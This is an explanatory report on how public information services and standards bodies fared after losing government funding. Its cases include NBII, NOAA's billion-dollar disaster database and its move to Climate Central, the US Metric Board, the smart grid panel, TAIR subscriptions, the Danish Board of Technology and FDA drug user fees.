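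The Library of Congress, the Internet Archive and Stanford's libraries each copied the NBII site. Stanford collected it twice between January 5 and January 13, 2012, finishing two days before the shutdown, according to Free Government Information's *NBII goes dark. Libraries do what they do*. Archive Team's *NBII* page also lists the site as saved.

Libraries copy a website with a crawler, a program that starts at one page, follows the links and stores each page it reaches. This works well for reports and lists but badly for a database, which builds a page only after a user enters a query. NBII's fisheries tool, for example, let users search by keyword, theme, location and data provider. A crawler could store the empty search form, but it could not try every combination and store the answers. To keep the tool working, someone would have needed the underlying records, the software and a server.

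A copy also could not continue NBII's work on standards. Hermann, Cotter and colleagues in 2009 described a biological version of the federal metadata standard, software for writing metadata, and a thesaurus of ecological terms that other computers could query. NBII and its partners also ran training workshops. Any good copy preserves the documents, but someone still has to revise a standard when methods change and persuade new data owners to use it.

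Curation also stopped, so an archived copy of the portal still lists the sources recommended in January 2012, including any that have since closed or gone out of date. *Budget Cuts Shutter Biodiversity Program* (Zielinska, 2012) reported that Michael McDermott, NBII's deputy director, expected the information to be harder to find even if the archive succeeded. The data largely remained on their owners' sites, as the budget office had promised, but users now had to know which owner held the data they needed.

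### NBII's successors

No single organization took over all of NBII, but some agencies already had replacements for the parts they needed. In a comment on National Parks Traveler's *Science Takes A Hit In President Obama's 2012 Budget* (2011), a reader who appeared to work for the National Park Service called NBII "a bit old as an information portal" and recommended the Park Service's own data store. The public could search that store for reports, maps and species lists, but it covered only the parks.

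In 2013 USGS resumed part of NBII's work by opening Biodiversity Information Serving Our Nation (BISON), a website for searching records of where species had been found. By 2022 it had retired BISON and was sending users to the US pages of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international network that governments fund jointly. NBII had been the American member of that network, and the scientific societies had asked USGS in 2011 not to leave it. American species records are therefore still available in one place, and their upkeep no longer depends on one line in the USGS budget. NBII's wider role, in which specialists recommended sources on subjects from fire to wildlife disease, has no comparable replacement.

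### NOAA's disaster database

NOAA's database was much narrower. It listed every US weather or climate disaster since 1980 that had caused at least $1 billion in inflation-adjusted damage. By the end of 2024 it contained 403 events, which together had cost more than $2.9 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Trump just made it much harder to track the nation’s worst weather* (2025). Insurers, journalists and researchers used it. Climate advocates told Utility Dive that local governments also used it for budgeting and federal aid applications.

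Each figure was an estimate that combined more than a dozen public and private sources, including federal flood and crop insurance claims, disaster aid records, firefighting costs and private insurers' losses. Insurance data leave out uninsured damage, so the analysts had to estimate how much property was insured. If insurers pay $600 million after a hailstorm and insurance covers about 60 percent of the damaged property, total damage is about $1 billion and the storm enters the list. If coverage is actually 65 percent, the total is about $923 million and the storm doesn't qualify.

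An outsider could therefore understand the published method and still have trouble reproducing a result. NOAA held a workshop with economists in 2012 to look for errors. In a paper the next year, the database's lead scientist Adam Smith and a coauthor found that the method for scaling up insured losses may have understated average losses by 10 to 15 percent. The analysts then corrected the loss estimates for earlier events.

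On May 8, 2025, NOAA announced that it would retire its *Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2025) database and add no data for years after 2024. The old reports and data would stay in its archive. NOAA attributed the decision to "evolving priorities, statutory mandates, and staffing changes". The reference to statutory mandates suggests that no law required the database, in which case managers could drop it without asking Congress. NOAA did not say in the notice how much money it would save.

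The third reason was staffing. NOAA had lost many employees, and *NOAA ends extreme weather database that has tracked cost of disasters*, a CNN report by Freedman, linked several of the agency's closures to those losses. But Smith said in an interview republished by Carrier Management (2025) that he had left voluntarily in April after pressure to stop work on the database. If so, the pressure helped create the staffing problem. The news agency AFP dates his resignation to May, so it is unclear whether he left before or after the announcement.

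### The move to Climate Central

Climate Central, a nonprofit that researches climate change and supplies material to journalists and weather forecasters, hired Smith that summer. The organization took responsibility for the data on July 28, 2025, according to its *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*. It relaunched the database on October 22 with the full record since 1980 and new figures for the first half of 2025. Climate Central (2025) counted 14 disasters in those six months, costing $101.4 billion. The January wildfires in Los Angeles accounted for more than $60 billion of that total.

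The relaunched database continues NOAA's series well. Smith kept the published method, and the database had 417 events, the 403 that NOAA had recorded plus 14 new ones. He filled in events back to January 2025, so the record has no gap, although users went without updates for several months.

The inputs are harder to judge. Most of the public sources were still available, and Climate Central's page links to many of them. But Glasser (2025), in *Billion-dollar disaster data returns*, reported that NOAA had used some data unavailable to outside organizations. Climate Central lists private property insurance data among its sources without naming the supplier or the terms. Smith may have obtained the same data through a new agreement or found a substitute, but an outsider cannot tell which. The difference could affect whether storms close to the $1 billion threshold are counted.

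The database was still active in late 2026. In January, Climate Central published its figures for 2025, which showed 23 disasters costing a total of $115 billion. By March the list had grown to 431 events, and the organization was assessing others. It had also restated past costs in 2026 dollars, which NOAA's archived copy cannot provide. In November it released a wildfire analysis, which Claims Journal's *Wildfires Causing $1 Billion in Damage Have Jumped in Frequency* (2026) reported to the insurance trade. Climate Central also planned to add disasters costing as little as $100 million, which NOAA's list had left out.

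The new arrangement has weaknesses. Donors fund Climate Central's free tools and can withdraw their support, as a government can. The organization permits noncommercial, educational and news use of the data, so an insurer may have to ask before building a product on figures that NOAA had given away. An agency that accepted NOAA's figure in an aid application might be warier of one from a group that campaigns for public attention to climate change, even though the same scientist calculated both.

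Climate Central took over the last stage of the work, but the federal government still pays for many of the earlier stages. The nonprofit's sources include the National Weather Service, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and NOAA's storm records. If those agencies stopped collecting the data, Smith would have to estimate much more or leave events out.

### Why only one service resumed

NBII's users had more than seven months between the June announcement and the shutdown, and NOAA's users had no notice, yet only NOAA's service was revived. The extra time helped USGS find new hosts for some applications, but nobody came forward to run the portal. NOAA's announcement made national news the same day, which probably did more to attract a new operator than NBII's notice on a website few people were watching.

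Confidential data does not explain why only NOAA's database was revived either. That database used private data that outsiders could not easily obtain, while most of what NBII listed was available from its owners, so NBII should have been easier to rebuild. NBII was hard to rebuild because so many people were involved. Someone had to deal with about 200 partners, review their sources and maintain common software, and USGS had been paying $7 million a year for this. Split evenly, this would have been $35,000 per partner. Many could perhaps have afforded that, but each would have been paying mainly to make other people's data easier to find.

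Smith's move is the most convincing explanation for the revival. He had spent two decades at NOAA's data center and led the database for 15 years, so Climate Central gained most of the necessary experience by hiring one person. NBII's expertise was spread among node teams in different places, so a rescuer would have had to recruit several teams and restore the links between them.

But Smith still needed an employer, and the politics of 2025 helped. The administration was cutting climate programs across the government, which gave a climate nonprofit and its donors a clear reason to save a well-known one. NBII, by contrast, had closed with little public controversy, under a president many conservationists supported, after its own users had said the money could be better spent.

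## Two US standards bodies: the Metric Board and the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel

Standards need less upkeep than databases, so they should be less affected when the office that coordinates them closes. The US Metric Board, an independent federal agency, coordinated voluntary use of the metric system for about four years before the Reagan administration ended its funding in 1982. The Smart Grid Interoperability Panel (SGIP) coordinated technical standards for the electricity network. The federal government funded it until 2013, and it then continued as a nonprofit with paying members.

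### A conversion law without a deadline

In 1971 the Commerce Department finished a study that recommended making American measurement predominantly metric within ten years. Congress agreed to a national program but dropped the ten-year target. The *Metric Conversion Act of 1975* set a policy of coordinating "the increasing use of the metric system" and created the Metric Board to carry it out. In his *Statement on Signing the Metric Conversion Act of 1975*, President Ford stressed that conversion would be "completely voluntary".

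The act gave the Board eleven tasks, including publicizing industries' conversion plans, encouraging standards organizations to write metric standards, educating the public and reporting to Congress every year, but "no compulsory powers". This was a serious handicap because a firm benefits most from going metric when its suppliers and customers do the same, so each has a reason to wait for the others. With a mandatory deadline, firms would have known when to convert, but the Board could only recommend a date and hope that enough of them followed it.

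Many gasoline pumps could not display a price above 99.9 cents a gallon, and the Board calculated that selling by the liter would save at least $94 million over refitting the pumps. It voted 13 to 1 to urge a planned, voluntary change to liters. But a station that switched alone risked confusing drivers who could buy gallons across the street, and by 1981 some stations had gone back to gallons. The U.S. Metric Association's *The United States Metric Board (USMB)*, a history by a group that promotes conversion, also describes a plan for chemical companies to ship and bill mostly in metric units by 1984. In an industry survey, 72 percent of companies agreed with the plan. The Board endorsed it but added that its endorsement was "not a mandate to proceed".

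The Board had 17 seats, most of them reserved for particular interests. Labor and small business had two each, and four at-large members represented consumers and others. This arrangement represented people who might have to pay for conversion, but it also brought in opponents. One of President Carter's labor nominees, Thomas Hannigan, had opposed national conversion since 1970. At a 1979 meeting, some members argued that Congress had never intended the country to go metric, while others replied that their job under the act was to coordinate increasing use of the metric system. They settled on a resolution that repeatedly used the word "voluntary" and stated that there was no national mandate to convert.

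### What auditors and critics said

GAO's *Getting A Better Understanding Of The Metric System* (1978) interpreted the law similarly. In GAO's survey of businesses and the public opinion poll it commissioned, 42 percent of small businesses and 23 percent of the people polled thought conversion was mandatory. Fewer than 20 percent knew the actual policy, which preferred neither system. GAO said the Board should help industries that chose to convert but not campaign for conversion.

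The auditors also doubted the benefits of conversion and expected it to cost billions of dollars, although they could not calculate a reliable total. In wine and liquor, they found that unit prices for most products in new metric bottles had risen by up to 11 percent more than those for products in the old sizes. But GAO also thought that using two systems for long would be inefficient and confusing, and it asked Congress to decide which should predominate.

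Metric supporters disliked the report, which an editorial in Physics Today described as essentially opposing conversion. The following year GAO clarified its position in testimony, *Oversight of the United States Metric Board* (1979). It said that Congress had not meant the Board to advocate or discourage conversion, but that the Board did not have to be passive. This was a fair reading of the act, but it left the Board with the difficult job of teaching people about the metric system without recommending it, while GAO was saying that the country needed to choose.

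Louis Sokol, president emeritus of the Metric Association, blamed the Board's members. After attending a meeting in 1980, he compared the Board to a debating society and accused Carter's staff of appointing known obstructionists. More enthusiastic members would probably have produced clearer advice, but they still could not have made a gas station switch to metric. The state officials who met at a Board conference in 1981 wanted Congress to give the Board more power. That year, the Board told Congress that it lacked the clear mandate needed to bring about national conversion, according to NIST's *The United States and the Metric System* (1997).

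### How the money ended in 1982

The Reagan administration requested no money for the Metric Board in its fiscal 1983 budget, on the grounds that the Board had "accomplished its mission to familiarize the public with the metric system", although the Board had just told Congress it could not do its job. In a letter to the American National Metric Council, an industry group, Reagan presented the closure as part of his effort to cut spending and inflation.

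Frank Mankiewicz, president of National Public Radio at the time, later gave an unofficial explanation in the Washington Post. He wrote that he had sent anti-metric material to Lyn Nofziger, a Reagan aide who shared his views, and that Nofziger had persuaded the president to dissolve the Board. The story is hard to check because Mankiewicz was claiming credit for private conversations. Even if it is true, the Board was vulnerable because opponents of conversion disliked it and many supporters thought it ineffective.

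The Board closed in September 1982, and the Commerce Department opened an Office of Metric Programs the next month. The Board had 35 staff and $2.6 million a year, while the new office had five staff and $300,000, about 12 percent of the Board's budget (Ranbom 1983, *Schools Given Good Mark on Metric Conversion*).

Under the 1975 act, the Board ceases to exist only when Congress determines by law that its mission is complete. The administration had judged the mission complete in a budget document. The Board lost its funding, but as with OTA, the law establishing it stayed in force. A compilation of the amended act current through 2021 still contains the section creating the Board and its 17 seats.

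### The Commerce office and the 1988 law

Commerce's office took over the Board's practical duties. It answered questions from businesses, looked for barriers to conversion and tried to keep federal agencies from adopting conflicting policies. Consumers, unions and small businesses had reserved seats on the Board and could vote on its positions at public meetings every other month, but they had no vote in the Commerce office, which was run by civil servants.

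Metric education had already lost its own federal program in 1981, when the administration moved about $2 million a year for it into general grants to the states. A consultant who promoted metric education told Ranbom that losing both this program and the Board had created a "vacuum". NIST's history also reports that conversion slowed after the Board closed. But companies with their own reasons to convert carried on. *A Metric for Success* (Carver, 1994) reports that makers of cars, tractors and earth-moving equipment switched during the 1970s and 1980s, and that almost all of their products and components became metric.

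When the Board closed, Americans lost an organizer, but the metric system was unaffected because the Board had never maintained it. An international bureau in France, created by an 1875 treaty, maintains the system on behalf of member governments. The United States has defined the foot and the pound in terms of the meter and the kilogram since 1893. Standards organizations write and revise the engineering specifications that use these units.

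In 1988 Congress made the metric system the "preferred system" for US trade and commerce and told federal agencies to use metric units in purchasing, grants and other business by the end of fiscal 1992, where practical. The agencies were slow to act, even though Congress could give them orders that the Board had never been able to give companies. GAO found in 1990 that most of the 37 agencies it surveyed had assigned less than one employee each to the work, and none had set a date for completing it. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an order that put Commerce in charge and required every agency to write a plan.

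GAO's *Metric Conversion* (1994) reported that more than 30 agencies had prepared guidelines, plans or progress reports. Few metric products followed, because federal purchases made up too small a share of the market to persuade most suppliers to change. Construction did better, partly because about 95 percent of building products could stay the same physical size and needed only metric dimensions on the drawings.

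Congress backed away from metric conversion when state governments and manufacturers faced the costs. A 1995 law stopped the Transportation Department from requiring metric road designs before September 30, 2000, although states had spent nearly $71 million converting their plans and software. A 1996 law limited federal demands for metric-sized concrete blocks and light fixtures. The Congressional Research Service's *Metric Conversion and the Federal Role* (1997) also reports that President Clinton vetoed a bill containing a House provision to abolish NIST's metric program.

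That program still exists in NIST's Office of Weights and Measures, so the Board's function has outlived it by more than 40 years, though the country has not converted to the metric system. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* marks the Board's correspondence and publications for permanent keeping, but handwritten changes on the form appear to mark for destruction eight cubic feet of letters and reports from the Commerce office that replaced the Board.

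### How the smart grid panel worked

SGIP grew out of the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. The act directed NIST, which now also hosts the US center for AI evaluation, to coordinate a framework of standards for the smart grid, an electricity network in which meters, appliances and control systems exchange data. If a utility buys meters from one company and billing software from another, both products have to use the same formats. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to agree on standards, which many had lacked for metric conversion.

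NIST created the panel in November 2009 as a partnership with industry and other interested groups. The panel did much of its work through Priority Action Plans, projects that each dealt with a gap or conflict in existing standards. NIST gives the example of SEP 2, a standard for exchanging energy information with devices in homes. Separate plans covered how to describe prices, how to signal customers to change their electricity use, how to report energy use, and how to move from the previous version of SEP to SEP 2.

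The panel also reviewed standards for its Catalog of Standards, a guide to the specifications and practices relevant to the smart grid. Equipment buyers could use it to find a suitable standard without searching every standards organization's publications.

Volunteers from member organizations did the technical work, with support from a paid administrator. NIST covered the administrator's full cost, about $5 million to $7 million a year, according to NettedAutomation's *SGIP will migrate to SGIP 2.0 in January 2013* (2012). A significant part of this money came from the 2009 economic stimulus law, so NIST could not expect it to last indefinitely.

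### From stimulus money to a member-funded nonprofit

NIST had intended from the start to move the panel out of government. On July 10, 2012, the panel's board voted for a plan to make the panel self-financing (Capkun, 2012, *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel transitioning to self-financed legal entity*). In December, NIST signed a memorandum of understanding with the new nonprofit, SGIP 2.0, which began operating on April 1, 2013.

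The nonprofit's chair told Electric Energy Online (2014) that membership had grown from 88 organizations to well over 200 during 2013. *SGIP Update*, a NIST presentation by Boynton and Prochaska (2014), lists 193 members at the end of May 2014. By 2017 the total had fallen to 112, according to TTC, a Japanese telecommunications standards body. These figures all cover the nonprofit period, so they cannot show how many participants left when NIST stopped paying for the administrator.

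Dues were a fragile replacement for NIST's funding. Splitting NIST's former $5 million evenly would have cost each of 193 members about $26,000 a year, or each of 112 members about $45,000. The nonprofit could reduce these amounts by spending less or charging small members lower rates. But each departure left the remaining members with more to pay, which made the free-rider problem worse.

The nonprofit was only partly "member-funded", because it went back to the government for some of its income. It signed a cooperative agreement with NIST in April 2013 and won another $2.1 million from NIST in a competition in November 2015. Wikiwand's *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel* gives the period of that award as January 2016 to December 2018. That is about $700,000 a year, or 10 to 14 percent of what NIST had once paid for the administrator. The nonprofit also received $615,426 in federal money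 in April 2016.

The nonprofit continued to produce new technical work under the new arrangement. Members added catalog entries, ran webinars, and published eight white papers in 2015, five in 2016 and three in the first three months of 2017. These counts are a crude measure of output, since one good specification can matter more than eight papers. Members also developed OpenFMB, a method for devices on the grid to share data directly. The North American Energy Standards Board, a separate industry organization, ratified it as a standard in March 2016.

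### The merger and the upkeep of standards

SGIP lasted four years as an independent nonprofit. On January 31, 2017, it announced a merger with the Smart Electric Power Alliance (SEPA), a larger group known for market research, conferences and advice to utilities. Daily Energy Insider's *SEPA, SGIP announce plans to merge* reported that SGIP's members had to approve the deal and that all SGIP staff would move to SEPA and continue their work. The groups completed the merger on April 3. Two days later, the Department of Energy's *Merging of the Minds* (2017) reported that the merger would benefit Orange Button, a federally funded program SGIP ran for solar data standards.

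According to NIST, SEPA has continued to promote the smart grid framework and the Catalog of Standards. The catalog needed a new maintainer more than the standards in it did. Engineers can keep using OpenFMB without SGIP if the North American Energy Standards Board maintains it, but somebody has to remove obsolete catalog entries, review new standards and notice when two of them conflict. NIST also kept its own duty under the 2007 law to coordinate the framework, so someone in government would still have been responsible for it if SGIP had failed.

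A published standard can therefore outlive the organization that wrote it if another organization has the right and a reason to revise it. Otherwise, it stays usable until the technology around it changes, which may take decades for a unit of length but only a few years for a data format. Errors can force a revision much sooner, especially if a weakness in the format lets an attacker interfere with equipment.

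### Did planned transfer preserve the work?

SGIP supports the case for planned transfer, because its catalog, its staff and several of its projects all moved to a successor. NIST had years to prepare, remained involved and kept paying for some of the work. The Reagan administration also expected industry to take over from the Metric Board, predicting that conversion would continue "through market adjustments". A five-person office and a private council that had existed since 1973 remained, and conversion slowed.

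The two bodies also differed in whether their intended users saw a benefit in the work. Utilities and equipment makers needed compatible products and could benefit directly from SGIP's work. Many of the Board's intended users saw no benefit in switching units, and a longer handover would not have changed that. SGIP also needed federal grants and merged after four years, so dues alone might not have sustained it, even with willing users.

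The transfer probably preserved the technical work better than it preserved broad participation. In 2015 SGIP described its members as utilities, universities, manufacturers, regulators, service providers, consultants, associations and government, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel (SGIP) wins NIST funding opportunity*. The list does not name consumer groups, though some may have belonged as associations. The loss of public-interest seats is much clearer at the Metric Board, where the law had reserved places for consumers and labor.

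The members also chose SGIP's 13-seat governing board from their own categories, so a group that could not afford to join had no vote. After the merger, four SGIP board members joined SEPA's board, including a vice president of the utility Southern Company. Utility Dive reported that the merger would add up to 100 organizations to SEPA's existing 1,000, so SGIP's former members would make up at most one in eleven of the combined group.

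## Subscriptions, a foundation and industry fees in place of annual public money

Dues never fully replaced federal grants at the smart grid panel. Three other bodies have lasted longer on new sources of money. The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), a plant genetics database, has charged most of its users since 2014. The Danish Board of Technology, which assessed technologies for Denmark's parliament, lost its state grant in 2012 and became a foundation funded by project contracts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and these fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs.

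### How TAIR lost its grant

*Arabidopsis thaliana* is a small plant that biologists use as a standard laboratory organism. Scientists publish about 4,000 articles on it every year. TAIR's curators, who are trained plant biologists, read new articles and record what each experiment showed about a gene in a standard form that researchers can search. Other databases reuse these entries, so TAIR's work also helps people who study crops.

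The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded TAIR with three consecutive grants, starting in 1999. In 2009 the staff learned that the NSF would cut this funding by 25 percent a year and end it in 2013. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016), a case study by TAIR's staff, attributes the loss to a general problem with research grants. Funders look for novelty, so an established database has to compete with new projects every few years, even though its users mostly want it to stay the same and be up to date.

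NSF and a British research council paid for a new portal, Araport, which opened in 2014 and combined data from independent projects. But Araport got most of its curated gene names and summaries from TAIR, the database NSF had just stopped funding.

TAIR's four remaining employees founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, in September 2013 to keep the database going. They settled on subscriptions after rejecting two alternatives. They had already tried voluntary sponsorship by companies, and concluded that it would always raise less than a compulsory charge and would reward free riders. They also considered charging scientists to submit data. That can work for an archive, but TAIR's curators entered most of the data themselves, and a fee would have discouraged the few scientists who contributed.

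### What subscribers pay for

Phoenix calculated each institution's starting price by multiplying the revenue TAIR needed by the institution's share of total use. With a target of $860,000, a university responsible for 1 percent of use would start at $8,600. Phoenix then gave discounts to larger subscribers, partly because one contract with a country is less work than dozens with its universities.

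An institution's use of TAIR turned out to be a better basis for pricing than its size. Dartmouth College used TAIR heavily, while the much larger Florida State University used it little. Phoenix sorted 685 institutions into four price tiers, with 57 in the highest and 456 in the lowest. According to Phoenix Bioinformatics' *TAIR Funding*, the top tier now starts at 10,000 paid page views a year, and the bottom tier covers institutions with fewer than 1,000. Companies pay according to their revenue. Librarians complained that they could not predict prices based on use, so Phoenix began offering fixed-rate multiyear contracts.

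TAIR's subscribers see new data every week, and everyone else can download it free after a year. Other databases can therefore still reuse the data, but scientists who need the latest findings have a reason to pay. Since 2025, individuals who register with a researcher ID have received 50 free units a year, enough for 50 gene pages or two recent data files. Classes, historically Black and tribal colleges, and institutions in poorer countries can get free access.

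### TAIR before and after the change

Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, close to TAIR's budget in 1999, and 98 percent of subscribing academic institutions renewed. Use hardly changed. TAIR had 401,471 sessions between September 1 and November 7, 2013, and 392,242 in the same period of 2015, a fall of 2.3 percent, while page views rose. The number of scientists contributing data rose from 97 to 123 a year.

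These figures are good evidence that the charges did not drive most users away, but weaker evidence that nobody lost out, because a count of sessions cannot identify the people who gave up. In September 2015, only about half of the internet addresses that connected to TAIR belonged to subscribing institutions. The people who wrote the study also depended on the subscriptions for their salaries.

Reiser, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *Recent major changes to TAIR*, give subscriber numbers that can be set beside those in the earlier study.

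| Type of subscriber | October 2015 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 2 | 1 |
| Consortia | 4 | 10 |
| Academic and nonprofit institutions | 146 | 220 |
| Individuals | 240 | 517 |
| Companies | 10 | 5 |

In 2022, Phoenix had 19 employees, took in $1.94 million and spent $2.06 million, according to a tax filing reproduced by Intellispect, a website that profiles nonprofits. The totals include services to other databases, so they cannot be compared directly with TAIR's $860,000. TAIR averaged 59,000 visitors a month that year, about the same as the 60,000 researchers reported in 2016.

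The database has survived, but with less capacity. Reiser and colleagues write that curation is slower than it was at the peak of NSF funding. In 2022 TAIR began to coordinate a new annotation of the plant's genome, meaning a revised map of where its genes lie and what form they take. The employees who had worked on earlier versions had left, so the team had to learn the job again. It could not find a grant for the project and relied on more than 100 volunteer scientists. The project took about 30 months instead of the planned 14.

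Much of TAIR's income is still public money. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* attributes 61 percent of subscription revenue to academic institutions and 25 percent to national subscriptions, which government agencies buy. But hundreds of separate offices now decide whether to pay, so no single office can close the database by cancelling. A general cut in research budgets would still hurt, because many libraries would be looking for savings in the same year.

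Few databases could copy this, because TAIR had tens of thousands of users and no close substitute when it started charging. The 2016 study advises some databases to deposit their data in an archive or join a larger resource, rather than charge users, if they lose their grants.

### The Danish Board of Technology

Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, set up a temporary technology board in 1986 and replaced it in 1995 with a public, independent institution with its own law. The Board advised parliament and organized discussions in which ordinary citizens questioned experts. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, lists Copenhagen's metro and genetically modified foods among the Board's subjects.

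In late 2011 the government planned to end the Board's funding in the 2012 budget. The Board's well-informed foreign counterparts objected, but they had no vote on the Danish budget. EPTA (2011), the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, wrote to every member of the Folketing to say that the Board had a leading role in the field. In the German Bundestag's *Statement for the parliamentary hearing on the possible closure*, members of all its parliamentary groups expressed their "deepest surprise".

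The public institution ceased to exist in June 2012, and a nonprofit foundation took over its name and work. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes the new body as a corporate foundation, a Danish legal form that earns income commercially and spends the proceeds on the common good. The foundation expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) in 2012.

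The largest change was in how the Board chose its subjects. The foundation planned to hold "thematic meetings" where its representatives and other interested groups would identify important projects, agree to cooperate and look for money. It would also take on projects that outside clients requested. A subject therefore needed someone to pay for the work, as well as a good case for studying it. Suppose a health ministry is planning a national system of patient records and citizens worry about privacy. The ministry may be the only organization with both a stake in the subject and the money for a study, and it may prefer not to commission one.

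EPTA also reports that the foundation considered it crucial to find outside funding without compromising its independence. Having many clients helps, because the foundation can keep operating if it loses one, and no minister can end all its income by cutting a single budget line. Clients can still influence a project by choosing which question to pay for, even if they don't interfere with its conclusions. This influence is harder to detect than bias in a report, because a study that nobody commissioned leaves no document to criticize.

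The link with parliament became looser. In September 2012 the Danish parliament's research committee agreed to a temporary cooperation framework for 2012 and 2013. Two members of parliament, one from the right-wing Danish People's Party and one from the left-wing Red-Green Alliance, sat on the foundation's temporary board of representatives. The committee later set out ways to continue cooperating and said it wanted the foundation to remain in EPTA. The arrangement preserved personal contact across party lines, but a committee had to keep renewing it.

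The foundation now offers project management, moderation, public participation and policy recommendations. The Danish Board of Technology's *Partners* page lists the Danish and European parliaments, the European Commission and Denmark's regions, but it appears to include past partners, so it doesn't prove that any of these contracts are current. Still, Denmark fared better than the US did with its Office of Technology Assessment in one respect, because it kept an organization that could use the Board's methods on new subjects.

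### Britain's parliamentary office

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in London began with private money and later became part of Parliament. Its supporters set it up in 1989 as a charity that relied on donations. Parliament took over the funding in 1993, first for three years and then for another five, and the two Houses made the office permanent in 2001.

The trial periods gave members years to read POST's work before they committed to paying for it indefinitely. Its main product, the four-page briefing it became known for, also suited them because any member of either House could read one before a debate. The American office, by contrast, wrote long studies that only committee leaders could order.

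Relying on donors could have raised the same doubts about POST's independence as relying on clients does about the Danish foundation's, but donations funded the office for only about four years. Since then, the people who use its briefings have also controlled its budget. This does not guarantee continued funding, since the Danish parliament had used its Board's work for a quarter of a century before the Board lost its grant.

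### How drug companies came to pay for drug review

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. By the early 1990s these reviews were taking more than two years on average because the FDA had too few reviewers. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992 to raise money through fees on manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* stresses that the fees were meant to "supplement, not replace" appropriations from Congress.

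Companies pay a fee when they submit an application, or half that fee if the application needs no new clinical data. They also pay an annual fee for each approved prescription product. A formula in the law sets the total to be raised each year, and the FDA then sets the fees so that 20 percent of the total comes from applications and 80 percent from the annual fees.

According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency spent $1.36 billion in fees on drug review in fiscal 2025. Fees covered 77 percent of the total cost, up from 74 percent in 2021. The agency as a whole depends less on fees. Counting all its fee programs, they made up 42 percent of its budget in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017).

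The FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that lists what the agency will do with the money, including deadlines for reviews and meetings.

Congress also attached conditions that keep public money in the program:

- The FDA's appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least as high as in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. If it is lower, the FDA has to refund the fees.
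- An appropriations act must specify the amount of fees each year.
- The FDA must spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation.

In fiscal 2025 the first floor required a general appropriation of $1,594 million, and Congress appropriated $3,522 million. The third condition required $288 million in appropriated spending on drug review, and the FDA spent $399 million. Congress could therefore have cut the general appropriation by more than half, and appropriated spending on drug review by 28 percent, without losing the fees. At either limit, a small further cut would have put more than $1.4 billion in fees at risk. The floors protect the FDA well against a collapse in public funding, but they give it hardly any protection against gradual erosion because they are adjusted for prices and not for the growth in the agency's work since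 1997.

The second condition means that the fees are still partly subject to the annual budget process. In practice, the process disrupts them less than it disrupts an ordinary appropriation. The full-year stopgap law for fiscal 2025 allowed the FDA to keep any fees it collected above the specified amount. The agency can also carry unspent fees into later years, and it ended 2025 with enough available for about eleven and a half weeks of operations. A body that depends on annual appropriations usually has no such reserve.

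### Why companies lobby to keep paying

The drug industry has reason to ask Congress to renew a charge on itself, because a company with a drug under review loses money every month it waits. If the drug will bring in $240 million a year, each month of delay postpones $20 million in sales, and some of that is lost for good because patents keep running. The full application fee was about $4.3 million in 2025, so a review that ends one week sooner roughly pays for it.

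The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) says that reviews averaged more than 29 months when the law passed, and that the median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. It also says that 70 percent of new medicines reached patients in another country first in 1992, while about 70 percent now win their first approval in the United States. The Chamber calls this a direct result of PDUFA. More reviewers surely made reviews faster, but the shift in where companies seek approval first could have other causes too.

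Compulsory fees also solve the free-rider problem that troubled the smart grid panel, because every company with an eligible drug has to pay. Drug companies are few, rich and well organized, unlike most users of a public database, and their lobbyists already deal with Congress.

The sunset clause keeps that support active, because the law expires unless Congress renews it. If it lapsed, the FDA would have to stop collecting new fees and might have to send reviewers home. Pink Sheet's *Don’t Expect Abandonment Of US FDA User Fee Programs If They Sunset* reports that people in the industry regard renewal as must-pass legislation because thousands of FDA jobs depend on it. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Exploring Furlough Possibility If User Fee Bill Not Enacted In Time* reports that the agency looked into furloughs as an alternative to layoffs when Congress was late with an earlier renewal.

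### The capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. Critics of PDUFA argue that an agency will find it hard to be strict with companies that pay most of its reviewers' salaries. *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Vogt and Randall, 2002) reports their complaints that faster reviews had reduced safety and that companies had recalled several drugs soon after approval.

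The evidence on whether the fees made drugs less safe is mixed. GAO found in 2002 that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before PDUFA and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. Those were only six and nine drugs, so the difference could easily be chance. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If Carpenter's group is right, the deadlines caused the harm, and Congress could impose deadlines without charging fees. But industry obtained those deadlines in return for its money, so the effects of the fees and the deadlines are hard to separate.

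The evidence of influence over the agenda is clearer. The log on FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between November 4, 2025 and January 8, 2026, and three with patient and consumer groups by January 9. Many of the industry sessions dealt with narrow technical points, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in influence. Even so, the FDA negotiated the text with industry and only consulted the other groups about it. Industry also examined the agency's accounts. Its negotiators asked why the FDA's payroll spending from fees had risen in a year of staff cuts, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *PDUFA VIII*.

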